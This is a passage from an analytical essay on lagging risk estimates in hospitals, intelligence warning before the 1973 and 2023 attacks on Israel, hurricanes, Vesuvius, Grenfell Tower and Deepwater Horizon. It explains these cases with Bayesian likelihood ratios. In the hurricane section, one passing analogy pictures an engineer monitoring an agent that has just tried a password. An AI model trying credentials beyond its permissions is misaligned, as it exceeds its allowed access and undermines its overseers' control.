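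Adding points resembles multiplying likelihood ratios, because multiplying ratios is the same as adding their logarithms. The score therefore combines the evidence, which is the step Edwards thought people did badly. It does this only roughly, because a fever also raises the pulse and breathing rate, so the patient gets points three times for what may be one cause. The total also doesn't show the trend, so a patient who went from 0 to 5 since breakfast gets the same score as one who has been at 5 for a week.

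### When the criteria are met and nobody calls

A score helps only if someone responds to it. Many hospitals have a medical emergency team, a group with intensive care skills that ward staff can call before a patient's heart stops. In the MERIT trial, researchers randomly assigned 23 Australian hospitals either to introduce such a team or to continue as before. The calling criteria included a systolic blood pressure below 90, a pulse above 140 and serious worry about the patient for any reason. *Baseline hospital performance and the impact of medical emergency teams* describes a timetable of two months of baseline measurement, four months of staff education and six months with the team in operation. The main outcome was the combined rate of unexpected deaths, unplanned admissions to intensive care, and cardiac arrests in patients without a do-not-resuscitate order.

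*Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system* (Hillman et al., 2005) reported a combined rate of 5.3 per 1,000 admissions in hospitals with the new team and 5.9 in the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. Staff had called the team for only 30% of the patients who met the criteria and later had an unplanned admission to intensive care.

That 30% is some of the clearest evidence of something other than estimate lag. The criteria were fixed in advance, so staff didn't have to work out a probability before calling. Some may not have noticed a reading, which would be information lag. Others may have noticed it but waited, perhaps because they feared criticism or wanted the patient's own doctor to decide. But nobody asked staff for a risk estimate at the time, so we can't rule out that some ignored the rule because they judged the patient to be safe. In that case,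 a low estimate did cause the inaction.

The trial is therefore weak evidence about what happens when staff do call. *Effect of the medical emergency team on long-term mortality following major surgery* reports lower long-term mortality after one hospital introduced a team, and contrasts that hospital's 48.7 calls per 1,000 surgical patients with the 8.7 emergency calls per 1,000 admissions in MERIT. The hospital had spent 12 months preparing. Tobin and Santamaria (2012), in *Medical emergency teams are associated with reduced mortality*, found a similar association across the hospitals of a large city after teams had been in service for two years. Neither study was randomized, so other improvements in care could account for some of the benefit, and surgical patients may simply need more calls. Still, the studies make it plausible that the trial's six months were too short for staff to get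 used to calling.

Even when staff call the rapid response team, they often call late. *Delayed Rapid Response Team Activation Is Associated With Increased Hospital Mortality, Morbidity, and Length of Stay* (Barwise and colleagues, 2016) covers 1,725 patients at a large American hospital. In 57% of cases, staff called more than an hour after the first reading that met the criteria. Of the patients with a delayed call, 15% died in the hospital, compared with 8% of the others. After adjustment for other differences, a delayed call was associated with 1.6 times the odds of death.

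The delay may not have caused all of those deaths. A patient who briefly meets the criteria and recovers within the hour may never need a call, so the delayed group consists of people who stayed ill or got worse. Delays were also more common on units with frequent monitoring. This could happen even if staff are missing the signs, because frequent readings catch the first abnormality sooner and the delay is measured from that point. More of the delayed calls came between midnight and eight in the morning, when fewer senior staff are around, which fits action lag better than a change in how well nurses judge risk.

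### Too many alarms

Hospital monitors sound so often that staff cannot respond to every alarm. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew and colleagues (2014) recorded more than 2.5 million alarms, many of them silent, from 77 intensive care beds in 31 days. Of the 12,671 abnormal heart rhythm alarms they examined, 89% were false.

*Alarm fatigue* is the slower or weaker response of people who hear too many alarms that need no action. Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed 36 nurses for *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time in a children's hospital*. No action was needed for 99% of the alarms about a patient's condition on the ordinary ward and 87% in intensive care. Nurses responded more slowly when they had heard more of these nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours.

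Part of that slowing may be sound judgment. If only one alarm in a hundred needs action, a nurse who finishes feeding another child first is not misjudging the risk. The nurse would be underreacting only if the response stayed slow for an alarm that really was more informative than the others. A busy shift could also produce both more alarms and slower responses. Either way, better training in probability would do little for these nurses, while removing the least informative alarms would make each remaining one worth more. (Whether false alarms have the same effect on the public is a separate question, which disaster researchers have studied.)

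Newer systems are designed to raise fewer and better alerts. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar et al., 2020) evaluated a program that calculated each patient's risk from electronic records at 19 Californian hospitals. Its alerts went to nurses working remotely, who reviewed each case and telephoned the ward if they thought it necessary. Among patients whose risk passed the threshold, 15.8% died within 30 days where the system was running, compared with 20.4% where it was not yet in use. The hospitals adopted the system one after another, in an order that was not random. After adjustment, the relative reduction in deaths was about 16%.

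*Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti et al., 2025) reports a randomized trial of software called CONCERN in 74 hospital units. The software gives the whole care team a risk score based mainly on how nurses keep records. A worried nurse tends to check a patient more often than the schedule requires and to add comments, and this pattern raises the score. Patients on units with the score had a 36% lower risk of death than those on the other units. They were also 25% more likely to have an unplanned transfer to intensive care. MERIT had counted such transfers as a bad outcome, but here the increase may mean that patients got help sooner.

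The nurses whose records went into the score had evidently noticed something before anyone escalated the case. Their estimates may have been good, and the doctors who could act may have lagged only because they had not heard about the nurses' concern.

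## Intelligence warning

Governments divide the work of warning much as hospitals do. Some people collect reports, analysts estimate what the reports mean, and generals or ministers decide whether to act. In the late 1960s and the 1970s, the CIA used likelihoods from its own analysts to calculate a Bayesian benchmark for crises that were still unfolding, which none of the hospital studies attempted.

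### The CIA's trials

*A Theorem for Prediction* (Zlotnick, 1967) describes a version of the poker-chip experiments in which psychologists at the University of Michigan replaced the chips with invented intelligence. Participants read about a series of events and gave a ratio for how much more likely each one would be if war was imminent than if peace would continue. When their ratios implied odds of 19 to 1 for war (95%), they typically estimated 2 to 1 (67%). When their ratios implied 19 to 1 for peace, they estimated about 6 to 1 (86%). They therefore underreacted relative to their own ratios, especially when the evidence pointed to war. The ratios may also have been too high, but this can't be checked because invented events have no true likelihoods.

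The CIA then replayed the months before the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Each development received a likelihood ratio and a reliability rating, meaning the chance that the reports of it were accurate. The rating served as an exponent:

odds after = odds before × (likelihood ratio)^reliability

One source quoted a Cuban who boasted that by September Cuba would be the "buckle" in a belt of bases. The boast had a ratio of 1.5 and a reliability of 0.5, so it multiplied the odds of a missile shipment by 1.22. Friction between Havana and Moscow had a ratio of 1 to 1.2 and a reliability of 0.8, which multiplied the odds by 0.86, nearly canceling that increase. Over the whole record, the chance that the Soviet Union would soon ship strategic missiles rose from an assumed 9% in January to 25% in mid-September and 50% by the end of the first week of October. The replay supported the official estimate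 of September 1962, which had judged a shipment unlikely, but it also showed that the odds were changing fast. The people who chose the ratios in 1967 already knew how the crisis had ended.

A later trial avoided that problem by running during a crisis. In August 1969, several intelligence officers warned that the Soviet Union would probably attack China within a month. Fisk (1972), in *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute*, describes how six senior analysts from different CIA offices first estimated the chance of an attack in September. Their answers ranged from 20% to 85%. Every week after that they gave a new intuitive estimate and also went through a separate procedure:

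- Each analyst listed the week's events that had influenced them, such as the fact that Moscow had called up no reservists.
- The organizers merged the lists and removed duplicates.
- For each event, every analyst estimated the chance that it had really occurred, its probability if an attack was coming, and its probability if not.
- Bayes' rule turned these answers into a new probability of war, which became the starting point for the following week.

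Suppose an analyst estimated a 25% chance of an attack, and thought a week without a call-up had a 50% chance of occurring if an attack was coming and a 90% chance otherwise. After such a week, the calculated probability of an attack would fall to 16%, regardless of the analyst's intuition.

For five of the six analysts, the calculated probability stayed below the intuitive one all month, and no attack came. The sixth started at 85%, and the calculated figure was always higher than the intuitive one, so the procedure gave the most alarmed analyst an even less accurate estimate. The record did help explain why the analysts disagreed. The sixth had treated the Soviet premier's September visit to Beijing as irrelevant, while a colleague considered it strong evidence against war. Before the trial, the analysts had accused one another of ignoring crucial facts, and nobody could check whether this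 was true. Fisk was more confident in the method as a way to keep records than as a way to forecast.

The CIA later used the method for regular reports. *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* (Schweitzer, 1976) describes those on the Middle East, which ran from autumn 1974 to June 1976. In one worked example, an Israeli minister says the economy is one of war and scarcity. An analyst gives this remark a 99% chance if Israel is planning to attack Syria and an 80% chance if it is not, which raises the probability of an attack from 10% to 12%. Such a small change is easy to ignore, but ten independent signs of the same strength would raise the probability from 10% to 48%.

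Schweitzer found that the calculations moved away from 50% "faster and farther" than the analysts' overall impressions did. Many analysts found this unsettling at first, though most said they later agreed with the result. This is field evidence of the underreaction that psychologists had measured in the laboratory, but it is limited because none of the wars happened. It shows that the analysts were slow to lower their estimates of war, not whether they would also have been slow to raise them. A procedure that simply lowered every estimate would have looked just as good.

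In *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, Zlotnick (1972) foresaw that researchers would need a great many trials to catch a few real surprises, because the status quo usually continues. The method also had practical problems. Some analysts adjusted their ratings when they disliked where their line on the chart was heading, until the CIA removed their names from the chart. The reports were at least three days old when they reached readers, and Schweitzer thought the process was too cumbersome for a crisis.

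Evidence could also become outdated. A government that honestly promises peace in June can change its mind in July, so Schweitzer's team periodically dropped older items and recalculated from the starting probabilities. This is a crude way to allow for change, and it discards old warnings as well as old reassurances.

### Small signs and a settled view

Most analysts never multiply ratios, and weak signs often fail to change their minds even as they accumulate. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, studied why, and the agency's essay *Why Bad Things Happen* draws on his *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*. Heuer argued that people form an impression from very little information but need much more to give it up, and that in the meantime they interpret each new report to fit it.

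One of his examples is an experiment in which blurred pictures of everyday things, such as a fire hydrant, slowly came into focus. People who started with the blurriest version needed a sharper picture to recognize the object than people who started later. Heuer inferred that an analyst who follows a crisis from its first vague signs may be at a disadvantage compared with someone who starts when the evidence is better. But recognizing an object is very different from estimating the risk of war, and in Sarnoff's card experiment, people who had watched from the beginning did not fall further and further behind.

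The difference may be that Sarnoff kept all the cards in view. American analysts, like the Israelis, failed to predict the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973. An official postmortem, quoted in Penney's *Intelligence and the 1973 Arab-Israeli War*, called their conclusions "starkly" wrong. The postmortem also found, according to Heuer, that analysts hastily compared each day's reports with the previous day's and did not systematically consider everything they had.

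Suppose the chance of an attack tonight is one in a thousand, and five signs appear, each with a likelihood ratio of 5. An analyst who assesses each sign separately, starting from one in a thousand every time, gets 0.5% five times and can correctly say each time that the sign is probably innocent. If the signs are independent, together they raise the probability to 76%. But if a single military exercise would produce all five, 0.5% is correct, so the analyst has to ask whether one innocent explanation covers every sign or whether each needs its own. Heuer recommended periodically re-examining important questions from scratch, which gives analysts a chance to consider the signs together.

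### October 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel at about 2 p.m. on 6 October 1973, the Jewish holy day of Yom Kippur. Israel's official inquiry, the Agranat Commission (1974), found that Military Intelligence had clung to a theory Israelis called "the conception", which held that Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike Israel's main airfields, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. The table combines the commission's interim report with further extracts from it in *Israel: What Went Wrong on October 6?* (1974).

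| Date | Sign | Assessment | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 24–26 September | Larger Syrian deployment, with anti-aircraft missiles | Northern commander worries that an attack would come with little warning | Some reinforcement of tanks and artillery on the Golan Heights |
| 3 October | Continuing concern about both borders | Head of intelligence research tells the prime minister that war seems unlikely, and nobody present disagrees | Cabinet discussion planned for 7 October |
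| 5 October | Enemy deployment without precedent, and numerous warning reports | "Low probability", even "lower than low" | No general call-up of reserves |
| 6 October, about 4:30 a.m. | New intelligence | War will start at 6 p.m. | Prime minister approves full mobilization at 9:25 a.m. |

This case is better evidence of estimate lag than most, because the official estimate was in writing and hardly changed while the warning signs accumulated. But it was the organization's estimate, and people inside the organization had raised their own estimates more. On 5 October, five of the six senior analysts of Egypt and Syria in Military Intelligence's research division thought war was certain or highly likely. The generals and ministers who read the division's review that day did not know this. They saw a long list of warning signs followed by the conclusion that the probability of war was low.

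The wording also made changes in risk hard to see. According to Ynetnews, the chief of staff, David Elazar, testified that "slim chances" meant "will not happen" in the army's vocabulary. When a warning of war arrived in April 1973, he agreed that the chance was low but thought it was the highest since 1967. A phrase like "slim chances" can hide a rise from 1% to 10%.

Earlier alarms had also given the Israelis some reason for doubt. Israel State Archives' *December 1972* records that the defense minister, Moshe Dayan, thought that month that Egypt planned to renew the fighting early in 1973. The April warning concerned the summer. Both periods passed without war, so it was sensible to trust such warnings somewhat less. But the October deployment was far larger than those before it, and officers still explained the Egyptian part as an exercise like earlier ones.

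Delays in passing on intelligence made the last night before the war worse. According to Tsoref's *Golda Meir's Leadership in the Yom Kippur War*, the head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, telegraphed from London that both armies were about to attack early on Saturday evening. Eli Zeira, the head of Military Intelligence, had ordered a delay in circulating dramatic intelligence gathered that night, according to a letter his deputy later wrote, which is described in The Jerusalem Post's *Reopened Yom Kippur War archive reveals new docs from Arganot Commission*.

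The commission's criticism of the chief of staff concerned action lag. It thought he should have recommended partial mobilization at the start of the week and extensive mobilization on Friday morning, even if the enemy's intentions were still unclear. An army can have good reason to mobilize when the probability of attack is well below 50%, if it would otherwise risk facing an invasion unprepared. The army had waited partly because Zeira had promised enough warning to call up reserves in an orderly way. Because it relied on that promise, it had no detailed plan for holding both fronts with regular troops alone.

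Zeira also chose not to use additional means of collecting intelligence that might have revealed more. A low estimate can persist because people who think an attack is unlikely see less reason to look for evidence that would change their minds.

### The night before 7 October 2023

Fifty years later, Hamas fighters crossed from Gaza into Israel at about 6:30 in the morning. *Israeli military admits failure to anticipate Hamas attack* (Sasipornkarn, 2025) reports that Israel's military inquiry found the army had grossly underestimated Hamas's capabilities. This account of the preceding hours comes from press reports of several inquiries, all written by people who knew the outcome.

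On the evening of 5 October, Hamas members began activating Israeli SIM cards and eventually activated 45. Agents of the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, dismissed the activations because a similar number of cards had become active at the same time the year before, according to Michigan Public (2025). The head of Military Intelligence rejected a request for a meeting about the cards as "unnecessary", Israel National News reports.

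Around 9 p.m. on 6 October, intelligence officers also detected rocket launch preparations and men entering tunnels, according to JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct 7 failures*. They considered explanations including a drill and a small raid by at most a few dozen fighters. They scheduled a fuller assessment for 10 a.m. the next day, then moved it up to 3 a.m., according to The Jerusalem Post.

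At 3:03 a.m., the Shin Bet told other security agencies that several Hamas brigades were activating phone networks, which together with other signs "could point to Hamas offensive activity". Half an hour later, the head of Southern Command, Yaron Finkelman, presented three warning signs to senior officials and named a surprise raid as one possibility. Israel National News reports that the main instruction was to raise readiness without moving tanks or scrambling aircraft, to avoid provoking Hamas. The chief of staff held a separate discussion at 4 a.m. At 4:30, the head of the Shin Bet briefed his deputies, and a team went south, but it was far too small for the attack that followed.

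All three kinds of lag probably contributed. Israel Hayom's *How the Israeli Air Force caught completely off guard by Hamas* (2025) reports that nobody in the military told the Air Force about the events in Gaza that night, which is information lag. The decision not to move tanks and aircraft came from fear of provoking Hamas as well as from a low estimate of the risk. Without a recorded probability from 3:30 a.m., we can't tell how much each mattered.

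Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* describes how officials found a plausible explanation for each of five signs, mainly that similar things had happened before. That explanation is incomplete without a count of how often they had happened. Suppose one of the signs, SIM activations on this scale, occurs on 90% of nights before an attack and on two other nights a year. The likelihood ratio is then about 160, enough to raise a starting risk of 1 in 10,000 to 1.6%. If the activations occur on one ordinary night in ten, the ratio is 9 and the risk stays below 0.1%. They are probably innocent in both cases, but a 1.6% risk of a mass attack would justify much more than a meeting in the morning.

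The earlier activation may have been connected to a planned attack. According to Ynetnews, Hamas had planned to attack during the Jewish High Holidays in 2022 and then postponed, and those holidays fall in the same season as the activation a year before. The connection is only a guess, but if it is right, officials were treating a near miss as proof that the sign was harmless. An engineer who dismisses an alert because "we had the same one last month" should check whether anyone found out what caused last month's.

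Israel misread Hamas even though the danger of doing so was known. In 2022, Finkelman had concluded that Hamas could achieve surprise only if it disguised an attack as a drill or if Israel misunderstood why Hamas had raised its readiness. The journalist Ronen Bergman reported that Finkelman made both mistakes in the 3 a.m. call. Finkelman later listed a failure to gather more intelligence among his own errors, according to Ynetnews' *Minute by minute, IDF orders issued in response to 1st wave*. The commission had made a similar complaint about Zeira.

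### Ukraine, 2021–22

Intelligence services that watched Russia mass troops around Ukraine in late 2021 disagreed about what the troops were for. American and British officials became increasingly certain that Russia would invade. CIA director William Burns flew to Moscow in early November to warn against an invasion, and on 18 February 2022 President Biden said he was convinced that Vladimir Putin had decided to attack. Russia invaded six days later.

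Washington and London had shared much of their intelligence with France and Germany, whose services remained doubtful. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the attack began and had to leave by road. General Thierry Burkhard, France's chief of defense staff, told *Le Monde* in March that the Americans had been right. French services had thought that conquering Ukraine would harm Russia so much that it would choose another option.

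The French reasoning resembles the Israeli conception, because both started from what would make sense for the other side. The French were also partly correct. Russia did suffer enormous losses in the war, while many American officials had expected Kyiv to fall within days. So an analyst can correctly judge an attack to be a mistake and still assign far too low a probability to it.

It is unclear how much of the disagreement was estimate lag. Some of it was probably information lag, because the Americans did not share all their sources. The allies also remembered the false American and British claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003, which were a good reason to rate the two countries' intelligence as less reliable. Still, the American and British estimates rose months before the invasion, so intelligence services can sometimes recognize the signs of an attack in advance.

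### Signals and noise

In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), Roberta Wohlstetter argued that the signs of the Japanese attack became clear only afterward, because beforehand they were mixed in with many reports that pointed elsewhere. Richard Betts went further in his 1978 article "Analysis, War, and Decision: Why Intelligence Failures Are Inevitable." He argued that analysts can't interpret ambiguous evidence without expectations, and that measures to prevent one kind of error tend to encourage another.

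Zlotnick's 1972 article gives a mathematical reason why signs that look damning in retrospect can deserve little weight at the time. Suppose a large country threatens a small neighbor. If it does not plan to invade, it may be applying pressure short of war, or it may intend nothing unusual. Suppose also that each new threat or troop movement has a 90% chance of occurring whether the country plans to invade or is only applying pressure, and a 5% chance if it intends nothing unusual.

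| Signs seen | Invasion | Pressure only | Nothing unusual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| 1 | 41% | 41% | 18% |
| 2 | 49% | 49% | 1% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% | less than 0.1% |

The third sign may look the most alarming, but it rightly changes the estimate very little. Someone who reviews the case after an invasion will see troops at the border and wonder why nobody reacted. Only a sign that would be unlikely if the country were merely applying pressure can distinguish between the two remaining explanations, pressure and invasion. In January 2022, American officials told Reuters that Russia had moved blood supplies toward Ukraine, which are much more necessary for a war than for a bluff.

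This argument justifies some slow revisions, but not a "lower than low" estimate of war, because the probability of invasion in the example stops at 50%. Wohlstetter's objection is also weaker for 1973 than for most surprises, since most of the senior analysts recognized the danger before the attack. A general answer would require records of crises that came to nothing, such as the archives from the CIA's regular rounds.

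### Well-calibrated forecasts and the cost of blame

Routine forecasts give a much more favorable picture of intelligence analysis than the famous failures do. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examined 1,514 forecasts about the Middle East and Africa that 15 Canadian government analysts made between 2005 and 2011. The analysts had given each forecast a numerical probability in internal versions of their reports, and 94% of the forecasts were on the correct side of 50%. A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, covered 2,013 forecasts expressed in words and again found good calibration. It found no support for the idea that the analysts did well mainly because their questions were easy.

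In both sets of forecasts, the analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Events they called 75% likely happened more often than that, and events they called 10% likely happened less often. For a rare disaster, underconfidence means giving too high a probability, which is the opposite of what the estimate-lag hypothesis predicts. But Mandel and Barnes counted a repeated judgment only the first time it appeared, so their data can't show how quickly analysts revise their estimates. An analyst could be well calibrated over hundreds of forecasts and still respond too slowly in the few cases where a situation deteriorates over a week.

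Mandel and Barnes calculated that making the forecasts more extreme would have cut the average calibration error from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points. Their adjustment turned 75% into 90% and 10% into zero. It would be dangerous in a warning system, because under Bayes' rule a probability of zero stays at zero whatever evidence arrives later. For this reason, Schweitzer told the CIA's analysts to replace any zero with a very small number.

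The Canadian analysts were more underconfident when a forecast mattered more to policymakers. In Policy Options, Mandel attributes this to the pressure of having to answer for mistakes. That pressure can also change which mistakes analysts prefer to make. Mandel and Barnes use "accountability ping-pong" to describe agencies becoming less tolerant of whichever error they made last, a miss or a false alarm. They suggest scoring accuracy over many forecasts, so that one dramatic error doesn't set the standard for the next estimate.

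Israel blamed individuals for the surprise of 1973. Shlaim (1976), in *Failures in National Intelligence Estimates*, observes that a search for scapegoats often follows a surprise. The Agranat Commission said that Zeira and his head of research could not remain in their posts and recommended ending Elazar's appointment. Their successors had an obvious reason to fear another miss more than a false alarm, though that doesn't prove fear shaped any particular estimate. In November 1977, when Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, offered to come to Jerusalem, the Israeli chief of staff warned publicly that the offer might be cover for another surprise attack. Sadat made the visit, and the two countries signed a peace treaty in 1979.

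## Disaster response

Like intelligence agencies, weather services and fire brigades must choose between acting on ambiguous signs and waiting for clearer ones, but they do so far more often. Hurricanes are especially useful for studying risk estimates because they approach over several days, which gives researchers time to ask people what they expect before anyone knows the outcome.

### Surveys as a hurricane approaches

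Most evacuation studies survey people only after the disaster. A review described by ISTSS, a society for the study of traumatic stress, found delays of up to seven years and few rigorous studies that followed the same people over time. Hindsight bias may lead someone who left home and later found it destroyed to remember being more worried than they were at the time.

*Understanding people's evolving risk assessments and decisions during tropical cyclone threats* (Demuth, Morss and colleagues, 2023) describes a survey that avoids this problem. When a storm threatened the American coast, the researchers asked the same residents the same questions in three rounds before landfall, about a day apart, and in a fourth round afterward. They also collected the forecasts, warnings and evacuation orders in force for each zip code, so they knew which official signs were available to each person.

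Demuth, Schumacher and colleagues (2025) surveyed people during Hurricanes Laura and Marco in 2020, Henri in 2021 and Ian in 2022 for *Collecting longitudinal, perishable social science observations during hurricanes*. People's perceptions of the risk changed as the storms developed, and so did the amount of forecast information they obtained. The changes depended on the storm and on the hazards forecast for a person's home. This is good evidence that people revise their early views during a storm.

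Evidence that residents respond to forecasts doesn't rule out underreaction, because a resident whose estimate should rise from 20% to 70% but stops at 40% has still responded. The 2020 and 2021 samples were older, whiter and better educated than the population, and such people may follow forecasts more closely than their neighbors do.

Earlier telephone surveys did compare residents' beliefs with the actual threat. As Hurricanes Isaac and Sandy approached in 2012, coastal residents overestimated the chance that hurricane-force winds would reach their homes but underestimated the damage those winds would do. They also thought wind was the greatest threat, when it was water. *Decision science perspectives on hurricane vulnerability*, which also covers Earl in 2010 and Irene in 2011, lists five obstacles to protecting oneself, including poor mental models of storm risk and the gap between subjective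 and objective probabilities.

A person can overestimate the chance of an event and still prepare too little for it. Similarly, an engineer might be too sure that an agent is misbehaving but have no idea how much it could do with the password it just tried. Asking a single question about "the risk" would not reveal both errors, because they can cancel out.

The decision to evacuate depends on more than a person's estimate of the risk. In *What predicts hurricane evacuation decisions?*, people read about a hypothetical hurricane. The strongest predictors of their intention to evacuate were the beliefs that leaving would reduce harm to them and that they could get hurt if they stayed. The study measured only intentions, and evacuating is harder than answering a survey. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) reports that residents advised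 to evacuate have cited travel expenses, dangerous roads and looting as reasons to stay. Fear of COVID-19 also discouraged evacuation among households that Hurricane Laura affected in 2020. Someone who stays home may therefore have the same estimate of the storm's risk as a neighbor who leaves.

### Normalcy bias and milling

Two ideas often appear in explanations of why people respond slowly to danger. *Normalcy bias* is the tendency to interpret signs of a disaster as part of ordinary life, and so to underestimate its likelihood or size. *Milling* means checking with other people and looking for more information before acting on a warning.

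The evidence for milling is much stronger. Disaster researchers have observed it in many kinds of emergency, and interviews with survivors of the World Trade Center attack found that people who looked for information tended to start down the stairs later. Experiments show that other people's behavior can also cause delay. Bibb Latané and John Darley (1968) let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke within six minutes. When two actors sat in the room and ignored the smoke, only 10% of students reported it.

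Milling can sometimes help, because a neighbor may have seen the river rise or heard a forecast the resident missed. Like the four engineers who each saw one alert, people who share what they know can reach a much better estimate than any of them had alone. Milling can thus shorten an information lag but lengthen the action lag. It can also mislead people, as in the smoke experiment, where each student could take the actors' calm as evidence that there was no danger.

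*Dynamic Simulation as an Approach to Understanding Hurricane Risk Response* (Meyer, Broad and colleagues, 2013) describes a website called Stormview that could help separate these effects. As a simulated hurricane approaches, participants follow the news, hear neighbors' opinions and say what they intend to do. Because the researchers control the information, they can change the neighbors' opinions while keeping the forecast the same.

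The evidence for normalcy bias is weaker because much of it consists of people who didn't act, and the evacuation surveys show that they may have had other reasons. A low estimate after the first sign can also be correct, since most smoke alarms don't mean the building is burning down. The residents who overestimated the chance of hurricane-force winds made the opposite error.

However, those residents had days of forecasts and television coverage to convince them that something unusual was coming. Normalcy bias may be stronger in a sudden emergency of a kind nobody present has seen before. Researchers are also least likely to have a record of anyone's estimates in such emergencies.

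### The Vesuvius exercise

From 19 to 23 October 2006, the Italian authorities simulated the reawakening of Vesuvius, in an exercise called MESIMEX. Scientists followed invented monitoring data without knowing what would come next, and about 2,000 people practiced leaving the danger zone. A computer model called BET_EF also forecast the eruption in real time. Marzocchi, Sandri and colleagues (2007), in *Real time eruption forecasting during a volcanic crisis*, describe it as a Bayesian event tree, which breaks one hard question into a series of easier ones:

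chance of eruption = chance of unrest × chance that magma is the cause, given unrest × chance of eruption, given magma

Suppose instruments show for certain that a volcano is restless. If there is a 40% chance that magma is the cause, and a 25% chance of an eruption if it is, the chance of an eruption is 10%. If gas measurements raise the chance that magma is the cause to 90%, the chance of an eruption rises to 22.5%. If the pattern of earthquakes then raises the chance that the magma will erupt from 25% to 60%, the overall chance of an eruption becomes 54%.

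The modelers set the starting figures from physical models and the history of Vesuvius and similar volcanoes. They also decided beforehand how monitoring data would change the figures, so other scientists could criticize the rules while the volcano was quiet instead of arguing about them during a crisis.

The exercise is weak evidence about whether the scientists' judgment lagged behind the tree. Comparing when each reached the evacuation threshold requires a threshold, and one chosen after the simulated eruption could favor either. The modelers' rule for setting it, which compares the costs of evacuating and staying, was not published until 2007, with the exercise as its worked example. Eurovolc's *Vesuvius Event Tree* also describes the main published analysis of the tree's performance as retrospective.

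The scientists also had an unusual reason to expect an eruption, since organizers rarely plan a mass evacuation drill around a volcano that doesn't erupt. Real volcanic unrest often ends without an eruption. In 1983 and 1984, about 40,000 people left Pozzuoli, across the bay from Vesuvius, after months of earthquakes and rising ground, but no eruption followed. A fair comparison would need many simulated crises, including some that end without an eruption, with daily probabilities from both the tree and the scientists.

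### Grenfell Tower

On 14 June 2017, a kitchen fire in Grenfell Tower, a 24-story block of flats in London, spread to the building's exterior cladding and killed 72 people. For much of the night, the fire brigade told residents to stay in their flats. This "stay put" advice relies on *compartmentation*, the ability of walls and floors to contain a fire within one flat. It is usually good advice, because people who leave may walk into a staircase full of smoke.

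Apps reports in *Grenfell Tower Inquiry diary week 54* that, according to the public inquiry, the brigade should have withdrawn the advice between 1:30 and 1:50 a.m. It remained in force for another 57 to 77 minutes, until 2:47. The inquiry found that the need for a mass evacuation was or should have been obvious by 1:50 at the latest.

Firefighters outside Grenfell Tower could see the most important warning sign, the flames climbing the building. The inquiry's chairman, quoted in Inside Housing's *All our coverage of the Grenfell Tower Inquiry phase one report*, called the stay-put policy "an article of faith" from which any departure was unthinkable. The brigade was also reluctant to believe that a building could fail to comply with the regulations.

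This is some of the clearest evidence of estimate lag in an emergency, although nobody wrote down a probability. Suppose compartmentation fails badly in one tower fire in a thousand. Flames spreading quickly up the outside and emergency calls from distant floors would both be very unlikely if compartmentation were holding. If each sign has a likelihood ratio of 100 on its own, the first raises the probability of failure to 9% and the second raises it to 91%. But if a commander thinks such a failure is impossible, the starting probability is zero and neither sign will change it, which is the same problem the CIA's analysts had with zeros.

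Action lag probably also contributed, particularly later on. The brigade declared a major incident at 2:06, but the stay-put advice remained in force for another 41 minutes. Inside Housing's *Stay put failed almost 90 minutes before Grenfell residents told to leave* reports that Barbara Lane, an expert witness at the inquiry, was particularly concerned about this period. She also noted that the tower had no fire alarm panel, so it would have been difficult to tell everyone to leave. Even a commander with a sound estimate of the risk would have had to improvise, because the brigade had no contingency plan for evacuating the tower, according to ITV News' *Grenfell fire* (2019).

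Some information also reached the tower late, because residents' calls went to a control room elsewhere in London, which had to relay much of what they said.

The advice ended within minutes of a new commander, Andy Roe, taking charge. This fits Heuer's suggestion that people who come to a situation late may judge it more accurately. But the fire was also far worse by the time Roe arrived, so it is unclear whether the change came from his fresh view or from stronger evidence.

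The Grenfell Tower Inquiry divided the night of the fire into periods and asked what people knew, or should have known, at the end of each. This keeps evidence that emerged at 2:30 out of a judgment about 1:50, though it can't entirely remove hindsight bias.

### The Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, the crew of the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, tested whether the cement at the bottom of a well was keeping oil and gas out. In a *negative pressure test*, the crew reduces the pressure in the well and checks that it doesn't rise again, as it shouldn't if the cement is holding. That evening the pressure in the drill pipe kept returning, eventually reaching about 1,400 pounds per square inch. No fluid flowed from a second pipe, the kill line, and the crew accepted that result instead.

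People on the Deepwater Horizon rig attributed the pressure seen during a test of the well to a "bladder effect", in which heavy fluid above a rubber seal supposedly pressed on it and squeezed the fluid below. According to BP's lawyers, as quoted in emptywheel's *BP fixed a negative pressure test before the well blew* (2010), company officials decided at 8:00 p.m. that the results justified ending the test and carrying on. The rig exploded less than two hours later, killing 11 people.

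A harmless explanation for a warning sign can keep a risk estimate too low by reducing the sign's likelihood ratio. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the cement has failed, and that pressure like this appears in 90% of tests on failed wells but only 1% of tests on sound ones. The likelihood ratio is 90, so the risk should rise to 83%. If the crew thinks the bladder effect causes such pressure in half of tests on sound wells, the ratio falls to 1.8 and the risk rises to only 9%. The crew would have combined the evidence correctly but learned little from the test.

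The bladder effect also didn't explain why the two pipes gave different readings. Both pipes led to the same part of the well, so a real bladder effect should have shown up in the kill line as well.

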